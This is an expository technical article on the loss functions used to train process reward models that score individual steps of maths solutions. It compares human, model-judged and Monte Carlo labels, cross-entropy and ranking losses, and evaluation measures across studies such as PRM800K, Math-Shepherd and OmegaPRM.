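# Training losses for classifiers that score reasoning steps

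## How a step scorer is trained and judged

A process reward model is a language model retrained to score each step of a written solution, usually to a maths problem. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Developers use step scores to pick the best of several sampled solutions, to guide a search while a solution is still incomplete, and as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training a process reward model requires solutions with labelled steps and a loss, which is a formula that expresses the mismatch between scores and labels as a single number for training to reduce. Developers use several quite different losses, and published comparisons of them have conflicting results. The comparisons also differ in where the labels came from and how success was measured.

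### A solution that goes wrong in its third step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 maths solutions written by language models and had experts mark the first error in each. One of the problems asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered it roughly as follows:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
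2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which points to n = 28.

The identity in step 3 is false (cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ), and the right answer is 152.

A process reward model scores each step by reading only its prefix, which is the problem and all steps up to and including that one. To score step 3, for example, it reads the problem and steps 1 to 3. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this suits search, where the later steps do not exist yet.

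The model's raw output for a step is the logit, a number z that can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps it to a number between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. Builders get the logit in different ways. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the part of the language model that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a single number. Li and colleagues kept the vocabulary and compared the model's outputs for the words "Yes" and "No" after each step. This is mathematically equivalent to using the difference between the two outputs as the logit.

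A good scorer might give the first three steps 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08. How it should score step 4 is less clear. Cosine is even, so the step is valid on its own, but it starts from the false line in step 3. Most researchers avoid the question. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained their model only on steps up to and including the first wrong one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness for prefixes instead of steps. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however many steps follow, so the prefixes ending at steps 3 and 4 both count as wrong.

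### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and makes progress towards the solution. A neutral step meets the same criteria except that it makes no progress, and any other step is negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they were not tied to one approach. Counting neutral steps as either positive or negative turns these marks into hard yes-or-no labels.

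People who can check competition maths are expensive to hire, but a strong language model can check the steps instead. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to verify every step in about 860,000 solutions. This method also produces hard labels, which include any mistakes the judging model makes.

Monte Carlo estimation requires only the correct final answer to each problem, not a judge of the steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model, which they called the completer, finish the solution from the prefix several (K) times. The Monte Carlo estimate is the share of these K continuations that reach the correct answer. It approximates the success probability q, the chance that this completer gets the answer right from this prefix.

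Suppose that K = 8 for the prefix at step 3 of the cosine solution. Two continuations correct the false identity and arrive at 152, and the other six reach wrong answers, so the estimate is 2/8. The soft label is this estimate, 0.25. A hard label needs a cut-off, and both Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues counted a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. Under that rule, step 3 gets a label of 1 and enters the training set as correct, despite its mathematical error.

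The estimate is also noisy. Li and colleagues treat the number of successes as binomial, like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. If the true q is 0.25, eight continuations produce exactly two successes only 31% of the time. About 10% of the time they produce none, which makes the hard label 0 instead of 1. Sampling more continuations makes the soft label less noisy, but it also makes the hard label more likely to be "correct" for any prefix with q above 0. This is because the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^K, which approaches 1 as K grows. With q = 0.05, a prefix is labelled "correct" 19% of the time at K = 4, 34% at K = 8 and 96% at K = 64.

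Wang and colleagues compared their automatic labels with hand labels for 160 steps, all from solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With K = 4 and a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. As K grew, this agreement fell, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the hand labels. The sample is small (the 86% could easily be off by five points) and the problems are easy, so the figure should not be applied to olympiad maths.

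The value of q depends on the completer as well as the prefix, and more sampling does not remove this dependence. A stronger completer recovers from more bad prefixes and fails on fewer good ones, so the same step can get a different label when the completer changes.

### What a loss does with a label

The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, and each training update changes those parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a step scorer, the informative derivative is the one with respect to a step's logit. Its sign determines whether the update pushes that step's score up or down, and its size determines how strongly.

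Suppose the model currently gives step 3 a score of 0.4. A loss that uses the hard label of 1 pushes the score up. A loss that uses the soft label of 0.25 pushes it down, although both labels came from the same eight continuations. A ranking loss that knows only that step 2 should beat step 3 pushes the two logits apart and has no target value for either. The three families of loss differ in this way:

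| Family | What the loss takes as input | What the trained score means |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-label classification | One step's score and a yes/no label | The probability of a "yes" label: that the step is correct, if people or a judging model did the labelling; that at least one of K continuations would succeed, if the labels are Monte Carlo labels under the any-success rule |
| Regression on success probability | One step's score and a soft label | An estimate of q for the completer behind the labels |
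| Ranking | The scores of two or more steps and the order they should have | Higher is better; the level itself has no fixed meaning |

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides losses mainly into pointwise and pairwise. Pointwise losses, which include the first two families, compare each step's score with that step's own label, while pairwise losses depend only on the difference between two scores. This grouping is convenient for the algebra, but it hides the difference in what the score means between the first two families. Regression can also use different losses. *AgentPRM* (2025), which scores the actions of language models that carry out multi-step tasks, fits expected future success with squared error, while Li and colleagues describe cross-entropy against the success ratio as the standard choice.

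The loss that Li and colleagues propose doesn't quite fit the table. Their model outputs an estimate of q and a second number for how reliable that estimate is. The loss is low when the observed count, such as 2 successes out of 8, is likely given both numbers. They trained four vision-language models this way and used each to pick one of 16 sampled solutions. On average over four benchmarks, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than after training on the plain ratio. It is hard to know how much of this gain came from the loss, because their selection rule also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps, and the baseline had no reliability estimate to use.

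### Correct, or likely to end well

A high score can mean that the step is correct, or that the solution will probably reach the right answer. Researchers use the name "process reward model" for models that produce either kind of score, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). Zhang and colleagues would keep the name for models that judge correctness and call the others value models. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the second meaning, defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

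Correct steps often have a high q and wrong steps a low one, but the cosine solution has a wrong third step and a q of perhaps 0.25. On hard problems, a correct step can have a very low q. Lightman and colleagues print a solution to "Simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°", a problem that their generator, a version of GPT-4, solved in 0.1% of its attempts. The solution opens by saying that 100° is not a special angle and that some trigonometric identities will be needed. No labeller would call that an error. But if the remark leaves the odds at about 0.1%, eight continuations will all fail more than 99 times in 100, and Monte Carlo estimation will then label the step wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both cases as label noise, which is fair if the labels are meant to record correctness, though the low numbers are accurate estimates of q.

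Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for MATH (competition problems), 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level problems). The solutions come from open models of 2024, and newer models may well make fewer such errors. The rise with difficulty still matters, because a classifier trained with a loss that looks harmless on grade-school problems may learn something rather different on hard ones.

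Which meaning is right depends on the purpose. q is the right one for deciding which half-written solution to continue, but not for finding the mistake in a finished solution. Common measures tend to suit one purpose more than the other.

### Three measures

Step accuracy is the simplest measure. One picks a threshold, calls every step above it correct, and counts how often this agrees with a reference label. The result needs to be compared with a baseline, because in the human-labelled data of Lightman and colleagues 73% of the steps are correct, so a scorer that approves everything reaches 73%. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning over images and text, thresholds the scores in the same way but reports F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). These are partly computed on the incorrect steps, so a scorer cannot do well on them by approving everything. The source of the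 reference labels also matters, since agreement with Monte Carlo labels shows only that the scorer has learned to imitate those labels.

ProcessBench F1 is stricter. The first step whose score falls below the threshold counts as the reported error. On a flawed solution the scorer must hit exactly the step that the experts marked, and on a flawless one it must report nothing. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained located the error in 53.1% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 95.3% of the flawless ones, which gives

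2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2.

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, and a scorer that never reports an error gets 0.

The reference labels behind this measure are good but took a lot of effort to produce. Three annotators with doctoral-level maths had to agree on the location of the error. When they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. For models that output only a score, F1 also depends on the threshold, which Zheng and colleagues chose to maximise F1 on GSM8K and then kept for the other three sets. This matters most for a scorer trained with a ranking loss, because its scores have no natural cut-off and part of its F1 depends on how well a threshold chosen on easy problems works on hard ones.

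Best-of-N accuracy measures how often a scorer picks a solution with the right final answer. A language model writes N solutions to each problem, the scorer picks the one it rates highest, and the accuracy is the share of problems on which that solution's answer is right. Papers usually report it alongside majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer and needs no scorer, and pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of the N solutions is right. No scorer can exceed pass@N. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, with eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, majority voting averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks and pass@8 averaged 74.7%. A scorer could therefore beat majority voting by at most 8.5 points on average, and differences between losses on this measure tend to be small. Because the measure checks only the final answer, it also gives full credit for a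 solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps, which a scorer should flag on ProcessBench.

To compare whole solutions, the step scores of each solution must be reduced to a single number. The minimum rule takes the lowest step score, the product rule multiplies all the scores, and the last-step rule uses the final one. These rules can rank the same solutions differently. For example, suppose one solution has six steps that each score 0.9, and another has three steps that score 0.95, 0.75 and 0.95. The minimum rule ranks the six-step solution higher (0.9 against 0.75), while the product rule (0.68 against 0.53) and the last-step rule (0.95 against 0.9) rank the three-step solution higher.

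Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. They noted that this slightly penalises long solutions. Using the minimum step score instead made little difference in their case. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the product rule reached 78.2% accuracy and the minimum rule 77.6%. Wang and colleagues used the minimum.

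If each score estimates q, multiplying the scores makes little sense, because successive estimates largely repeat the same information and the product counts it repeatedly. The last score already refers to the complete solution, and Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step rule worked better for scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels. Scores from a ranking loss are not probabilities, so the rule for combining them has to be chosen by experiment.

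## Binary cross-entropy on yes/no labels: PRM800K and Math-Shepherd

Most developers of step scorers begin with yes/no labels and binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-way classification. For a step with label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and score p = σ(z), the loss is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each step, because the other is multiplied by zero. A score of 0.4 gives a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if the label is 1, and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if it is 0. The loss approaches zero as the score approaches the label, and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite value. For example, a score of 0.01 on a step labelled correct gives a loss of 4.6.

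The loss for a solution is the sum or the average of its step losses. Summing gives every step in the training set equal weight, while averaging gives every solution equal weight, so a wrong step in a four-step solution counts five times as much as one in a twenty-step solution.

### The gradient and the best possible score

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two cancels the awkward factor and leaves

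∂L/∂z = p − y.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a step's logit is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model scores a step 0.4 and the label is 1, the derivative is −0.6 and training raises the logit. If the label is 0, the derivative is 0.4 and training lowers it. A wrong step scored 0.99 has a derivative of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, while a wrong step scored 0.01 has a derivative of only 0.01.

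This gradient also shows what the model learns when labels conflict. If the model cannot tell a group of prefixes apart, and a share η of them has the label 1, the average derivative over the group is p − η. It is negative when the score p is below η and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = η. The best score is therefore the probability of a positive label given the prefix. If three out of four such prefixes have positive labels, the best score is 0.75, and the average loss on them cannot fall below 0.56.

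A real network only approximates this optimum, and the optimum's meaning depends on who or what produced the labels. Later training sets mostly follow one of two from 2023, PRM800K, which has human labels, or Math-Shepherd, which has Monte Carlo labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives its labels with the proof checker Lean, but reports that step labels still come mostly from human annotators or sampled continuations.

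### PRM800K: human labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected and released PRM800K. After filtering, the dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Most of the labels come from ten rounds of collection. In each round, the researchers used their current scorer to rank new solutions, showed labellers the highest-ranked ones with wrong final answers, and retrained the scorer on the results. Only 14% of the solutions in the combined data reach the right answer.

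This selection affects what the scores mean, because the optimal score is a probability within the training set. Lightman and colleagues observed a slight bias towards positive labels. The opposite might be expected, since a plausible opening is more likely to contain an error in a collection of failures than in ordinary samples, which would make the trained scorer too harsh on ordinary solutions. When Lightman and colleagues later used their large scorer to label data for smaller models, they compensated for the bias by counting a step as wrong if its probability of a negative label exceeded 20%.

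The loss for PRM800K is three-way cross-entropy rather than binary. After each step, the model predicts a single token that stands for positive, neutral or negative, and training maximises the log-likelihood of the labeller's choice. The gradient for each logit has the same form as before. It is the predicted probability minus 1 for the chosen label, and the predicted probability itself for the other two.

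The third label, neutral, made it possible to postpone a decision about ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. "Let's Verify Step by Step" counted neutral steps as positive at test time to get the 78.2% (product rule) and 77.6% (minimum rule) mentioned earlier. Counting them as negative gave 77.4% (product) and 77.8% (minimum). The test set had 500 problems, so the largest difference among these scores is four problems.

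Steps after the first error contribute nothing to this loss. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling there to keep the comparison with outcome reward models simple, because the step labels on a flawed solution then add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also made labelling cheaper. For its baseline scorers, *AutoPRM* (2024) instead counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect too. A ten-step solution with an error in step 3 then contributes eight negative terms instead of one. The model also learns a different quantity for late steps, the probability that no error has occurred so far. A model trained under the stopping convention is never trained on prefixes with an earlier error, so its scores for them are extrapolations.

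The best-of-N result showed that step labels were worth collecting. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting on the MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions, and step labels again gave better results. These experiments compared kinds of supervision but did not compare cross-entropy with another loss.

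### Math-Shepherd: labels from sampled continuations

For Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues generated a larger training set without labellers. They sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of their 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They then used a 7-billion-parameter completer to continue every prefix eight times and converted the outcomes into hard labels with the any-success rule.

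Math-Shepherd trains its scorer with binary cross-entropy. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, so it is a log-likelihood to maximise, which gives the same result.) It uses two classes because adding a third made little difference, so ambiguous steps have no class of their own. A valid remark that makes no progress gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the completer can still solve the problem. Math-Shepherd also had soft labels, but hard ones were more convenient because an ordinary language-model training pipeline can handle them as two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential".

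With 256 solutions per problem, the results were as follows:

| Model that wrote the solutions | Test set | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH (500 problems) | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH (500 problems) | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

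These averages cover three groups of samples from 2023 models and are now of historical interest. The gain over the outcome reward model ranges from 0.7 to 4.1 points, depending on which model generated the solutions.

On MATH, Wang and colleagues also found that their automatic labels trained a better scorer than PRM800K did. They gave two explanations other than label accuracy. The PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4 and looked different from those of the open models in the test, and their own dataset was four times larger. The result therefore doesn't show that labels based on eight continuations are more accurate than human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues later found no gap. They used released scorers to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a Math-Shepherd scorer and a PRM800K scorer both averaged 60.4% over three benchmarks. The two scorers were built on different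 language models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either.

Wang and colleagues also compared scorers trained on hard and soft labels, and the two performed about equally well. They gave no accuracies, so the size of any difference is unknown. They suggested that the hard labels were already good enough, but the mathematics of the any-success rule could also explain the result.

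### What the any-success rule teaches the model

The any-success rule gives a step the label 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, since all K continuations fail with probability (1 − q)^K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the probability of a positive label, so the model learns 1 − (1 − q)^K rather than q.

| Success probability q | Target at K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
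| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The distortion comes from labeling a prefix positive if any of its K continuations reaches the correct answer, not from the use of hard labels. The column for K = 1 shows this. With one continuation per prefix, the hard labels are noisy, but their average is q, and cross-entropy recovers it. Keeping all K outcomes as separate labels for the prefix would also make q the target, as cross-entropy on soft labels does.

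With K = 8, the target passes 0.5 when q is only 0.083. A scorer that learned its target perfectly and used a threshold of 0.5 would therefore report an error only where the completer fails more than eleven times in twelve. The false third step in the cosine solution, where q is 0.25, would score 0.90. At high q, the targets are nearly equal. A prefix with q = 0.9 is almost twice as likely to succeed as one with q = 0.5, but its target is only 0.004 higher.

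One could try to undo the distortion by solving for q, which gives q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/K). This works tolerably for mid-range scores but badly for scores near 1, where a tiny error in the score becomes a large error in q. For K = 8, a score of 0.99 gives q = 0.44, while a score of 0.999 gives q = 0.58.

Because 1 − (1 − q)^K rises with q, a scorer that learned this target exactly would still rank any two prefixes in the same order as one that learned q. Under the minimum rule, which Wang and colleagues used, both scorers would also identify the same weakest step in each solution and choose the same solution. This may explain, without any assumption about label quality, why hard and soft labels performed alike in their tests. Under the product rule, however, the distortion can change which solution ranks first.

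It also does not fully cover real networks, which cannot compute q exactly from a prefix. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between prefixes within group A or within group B. All prefixes in A have q = 0.3, while half of those in B have q = 0.8 and half have q = 0. The average q is 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B, so soft labels rank B higher. With K = 8, the any-success targets average 0.94 in A and 0.50 in B, so they rank A higher. The order is guaranteed only to the extent that the model can distinguish between prefixes with different success probabilities.

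### Cross-entropy as a prediction of the first error

Human labels that stop at the first mistake allow another reading of the same loss. Gadetsky and colleagues write the training objective for process reward models as the likelihood of the first error's position. Let r_t be the score of step t, read as the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are. For the first error to be in step j, steps 1 to j − 1 must be correct and step j wrong. By the chain rule of probability,

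P(first error at j) = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(j−1) × (1 − r_j).

The probability of no error at all is the product of all the scores, which is the solution score that Lightman and colleagues used. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln P = −ln r_1 − ln r_2 − … − ln r_(j−1) − ln(1 − r_j).

Each term is the binary cross-entropy of one step, with the label 1 before the first mistake and 0 at the mistake. Later steps add no terms. Training on the steps up to the first mistake is therefore the same as training the model to predict where that mistake is.

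The first three steps of the cosine solution, with scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08, illustrate this. The model gives a probability of 0.03 that the first error is in step 1, about 0.05 that it is in step 2, and 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.85 that it is in step 3. The remaining 0.07 is the probability that the first error is in step 4 or that there is no error. The first error is in step 3, so the loss is −ln 0.85, or about 0.17, which is also the sum of the three step losses.

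This reading also suggests a different way to locate errors. ProcessBench picks the first step that scores below a threshold, but one can instead pick the most probable position, as Gadetsky and colleagues do for their baseline, a language-model judge. The two rules can disagree. If all four steps of a solution score 0.7, the first rule finds no error at a threshold of 0.5. The second rule picks step 1, because a first error there has a probability of 0.30, while the probability of no error is only 0.7^4 = 0.24.

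A 0 in Monte Carlo labels does not always mark the point where a solution went wrong for good. The completer may fail eight times from one prefix and succeed once from the next, which produces a 0 followed by a 1. Cross-entropy can still train on such a sequence.

### Whether the loss ignores the links between steps

The most common objection to cross-entropy is that it evaluates each reasoning state independently. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, argue that it therefore overlooks how steps depend on each other and how much each contributes. They add that little theory connects the classification approach with the reward it should approximate.

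The network reads the whole prefix before it scores a step, so the first part is wrong as a claim about the model. The network can give "cosine is even" a high score after a sound derivation and a low score after a false identity. A single pass over the solution can produce all the scores. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), for example, trains the predictions at the last token of every step together. The steps also share the network's parameters, so an update for step 2 usually changes the score of step 3.

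A loss can sum separate terms without assuming that the steps are independent. The first-error log-likelihood, for example, is such a sum, and it is the log of an exact joint probability because each term is conditional on the steps before it. Cross-entropy is minimized by predicting the probability of a positive label. Whether developers want that probability as the reward depends on how the labels are defined, and under the any-success rule it often is not the reward they want.

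The rest of the objection is that the gradient on the logit of step 3 is p_3 − y_3, whatever score step 2 has. If both steps have the label 1, training moves both scores towards 1, even if the success probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3 between them. A ranking loss could train the model to score step 2 higher, but it would need information that step 2 is better, which two identical labels do not contain. That information has to come from finer labels or from an assumption about how success probabilities change along a solution. Li and Li derive their ranking loss from such an assumption.

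## OmegaPRM: three losses on the same search data

Two steps with the same yes/no label can have very different success estimates, and a loss can use that difference only if the labels preserve it. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this matters in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). They trained one scorer on the estimates themselves, another on yes/no labels derived from them, and a third on preferences between alternative next steps. The estimates came from a search algorithm called OmegaPRM.

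### Estimates from a binary search

Math-Shepherd's method samples K continuations from every prefix of a solution, which takes 128 continuations for a solution of 16 steps with K = 8. OmegaPRM needs fewer because it looks only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer, cuts it in the middle and samples eight continuations from the cut. If at least one reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and repeats the procedure on the second half. If all eight fail, it repeats the procedure on the first half. Four rounds narrow 16 steps down to one, using 32 continuations.

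The algorithm stores each tested prefix as a node in a tree, along with its Monte Carlo estimate and continuations. The failed continuations are new solutions with wrong answers, so later searches can start from them. OmegaPRM prioritizes failures from prefixes that usually succeed, because Luo and colleagues expected these avoidable mistakes to be the most useful for a scorer to detect. As the tree grows, several alternative next steps branch off from the same prefix, and these sibling steps make pairwise training possible.

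A "step" in this data is a piece of text about a sixteenth as long as an average solution, and it can end mid-sentence. The problems are the 12,000 MATH training problems, minus those the model solved in all or none of 32 attempts. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million step labels.

### The soft-label loss and its minimum

For the soft-label loss, the estimate itself replaces the yes/no label. If s is the share of the K continuations that succeed, the loss for a step is

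L = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)].

Both terms now usually contribute to the loss. Step 3 of the cosine solution, with s = 0.25 and a score of 0.4, has a loss of 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.51 = 0.61. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − s = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so training lowers the score.

If the eight continuations were repeated many times for the same prefix, the label s would vary, but its average would be q, because each continuation succeeds with probability q. The average derivative would therefore be p − q, so the average loss has its single minimum at p = q, as with yes/no labels. (Squared error has the same minimum.) The loss does not fall to zero there. At q = 0.5, it is 0.69 even when the score is exactly right, so a higher training loss with soft labels than with hard ones does not indicate a worse scorer.

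The soft-label loss is also an average of ordinary yes/no losses. If c of the K continuations succeed, then

L = (1/K) × [c × (−ln p) + (K − c) × (−ln(1 − p))],

which is the result of giving each continuation its own yes/no label. A related method appears in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which deals with disagreement among human annotators, not with process reward models. It draws a new yes/no label from the soft label at the start of each pass through the data. The average gradient is the same as with the soft label, but the individual updates are noisier.

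*From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trains a step scorer with soft-label cross-entropy, gives another argument for this loss, which is that uncertain labels, near 0.5, contribute weaker gradients. The formula p − s supports this only for steps that the model currently scores near 0.5. If the current score is 0.9, a label of 0.5 gives a derivative of 0.4, while a label of 1 gives −0.1. A label of 0.5 can also be a precise estimate, if it comes from thousands of continuations of a prefix from which the completer succeeds half the time.

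With eight continuations, however, the estimate is imprecise. The number of successes has variance Kq(1 − q), so the fraction of continuations that succeed has standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/K). At q = 0.5 and K = 8, this is √(0.25/8) = 0.18, and a prefix gets a label of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29% of the time. At q = 0.1 or 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.11. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many continuations.

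These errors tend to cancel out across many similar prefixes. But training pairs each prefix with one fixed estimate, which a large network can memorise. For this reason, Li and colleagues object that cross-entropy treats the noisy share as if it were q, and they prefer to model the number of successes. If K is the same for every prefix, that change alone makes no difference, because the probability of c successes is proportional to p^c × (1 − p)^(K − c), and its negative logarithm is K times the soft-label loss plus a constant. The new part of their loss is the reliability estimate they add.

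### The Bradley-Terry loss

The pairwise loss comes from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength w, and option A beats option B with probability w_A/(w_A + w_B). An option three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. To get strengths from a network, one sets w = e^z, where z is the logit. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(z_A) then gives

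P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B))) = σ(z_A − z_B).

If one knows which step is better, the loss is −ln σ(z_better − z_worse). It depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same loss, 0.31, as logits of 12 and 11. *O1-CODER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives this version for a model that scores steps towards a computer program, but does not compare it with a pointwise loss.

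Luo and colleagues use a graded version. Suppose two sibling steps, A and B, have estimates a and b, and one samples a single continuation from each. A wins if its continuation succeeds and B's fails, which has probability a(1 − b). If both succeed or both fail, there is a tie, and each side gets half of its probability. The preference for A is then

t = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b).

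Estimates of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B give t = 0.75. The loss is the cross-entropy between t and σ(z_A − z_B). Its derivative is σ(z_A − z_B) − t with respect to z_A and the negative of that with respect to z_B, so the loss pushes the two logits equally in opposite directions.

The formula applies only when both estimates are above zero. Luo and colleagues call the case with one zero estimate straightforward, which presumably means that the other step gets t = 1. This brings back the any-success rule, because one success in eight against none counts as a certain win, while two successes against one give t = 0.56. When q is low, such certain wins are often due to chance. If two siblings both have q = 0.1, exactly one of them fails all eight times in about 49% of cases, and the other is then labeled the certain winner even though the steps are equally good.

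Splitting the ties also makes the targets inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three siblings have estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The preference for each over the next is 0.7, which requires a logit gap of 0.85, so the gap between the best and the worst should be 1.69. But the preference for the best over the worst is 0.9, which requires a gap of 2.20. No set of logits satisfies all three preferences, so the scorer can only approximate them. Ignoring ties instead would give a step with estimate a odds of a(1 − b) to b(1 − a) of beating a step with estimate b. The logit gap would then be ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b)), which is the same gap that the soft-label loss trains toward. But an estimate of 1, which is common with eight continuations, would require an infinite gap.

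### What the accuracy figures measure

Luo and colleagues measured how accurately each scorer classified steps on a small test set they built from MATH test problems. The soft-label scorer reached 70.1%, the pairwise scorer 64.2% and the hard-label scorer 63.3%. Luo and colleagues do not state how many steps the set contains, what share of them is correct, where the reference labels came from or which threshold they used. It is therefore unclear whether 70.1% is higher than the accuracy a scorer would get by approving every step.

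The missing details also determine which loss has the advantage. Suppose the reference labels follow the any-success rule and the threshold is 0.5. The hard-label scorer then has the advantage because it was trained for exactly this task, while the soft-label scorer rejects every step with a q between 0.08 and 0.5, most of which are labeled correct. A win for soft labels would be impressive in this case. If steps are instead labeled correct when more than half of the continuations succeed, the soft-label scorer has the advantage, because the hard-label scorer accepts nearly every step. With human labels, the result depends on the problems. Soft labels help with flawed steps from which the completer often recovers, such as step 3 of the cosine solution, and hurt with sound steps on problems that the completer rarely solves.

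The pairwise scorer is at a disadvantage whichever reference labels are used. Its loss compares only sibling steps, so it doesn't keep scores on the same scale across problems. A scorer could rank every pair of siblings correctly and still classify steps poorly with a single threshold. Its 64.2% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would choose between next steps in a search.

Some of the differences between the scorers may also be due to chance. If the test set had 500 steps, the difference between two scorers with independent errors would have a standard error of about three points. The 0.9-point gap between the pairwise and hard-label scorers could then easily be due to chance, but the soft-label scorer's lead would probably be real.

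Luo and colleagues did not test how the choice of loss affects answer selection. Their main experiments used soft labels and compared training sets. They selected each answer by a vote over 64 solutions per problem, weighted by the scorer. On 500 MATH problems with solutions from Gemini Pro, plain majority voting reached 67.2%, voting with a PRM800K scorer 67.6%, and voting with the OmegaPRM scorer 69.4%. With Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 54.7%, 57.2% and 58.2%. The abstract reports a rise from 51% to 69.4% for Gemini Pro, but plain majority voting accounts for about 16 points of that rise and the OmegaPRM scorer for 2.2.

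### The same pipeline for problems with images

*MM-PRM* (2025) fills part of this gap. It adapts OmegaPRM to school maths problems with images and produces about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 problems. It compares soft labels with any-success hard labels on best-of-16 accuracy, but does not include a pairwise loss. The test set has 500 problems, and picking one of the 16 solutions at random gives 33.9% accuracy.

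| Rule for combining step scores | Soft labels | Hard labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 37.4% | 36.8% | 0.6 |
| Mean of the odds p/(1 − p) | 42.8% | 37.0% | 5.8 |
| Product | 42.0% | 36.0% | 6.0 |
| Maximum | 43.4% | 35.6% | 7.8 |
| Average | 43.0% | 34.4% | 8.6 |
| Sum of the logits | 43.2% | 33.8% | 9.4 |

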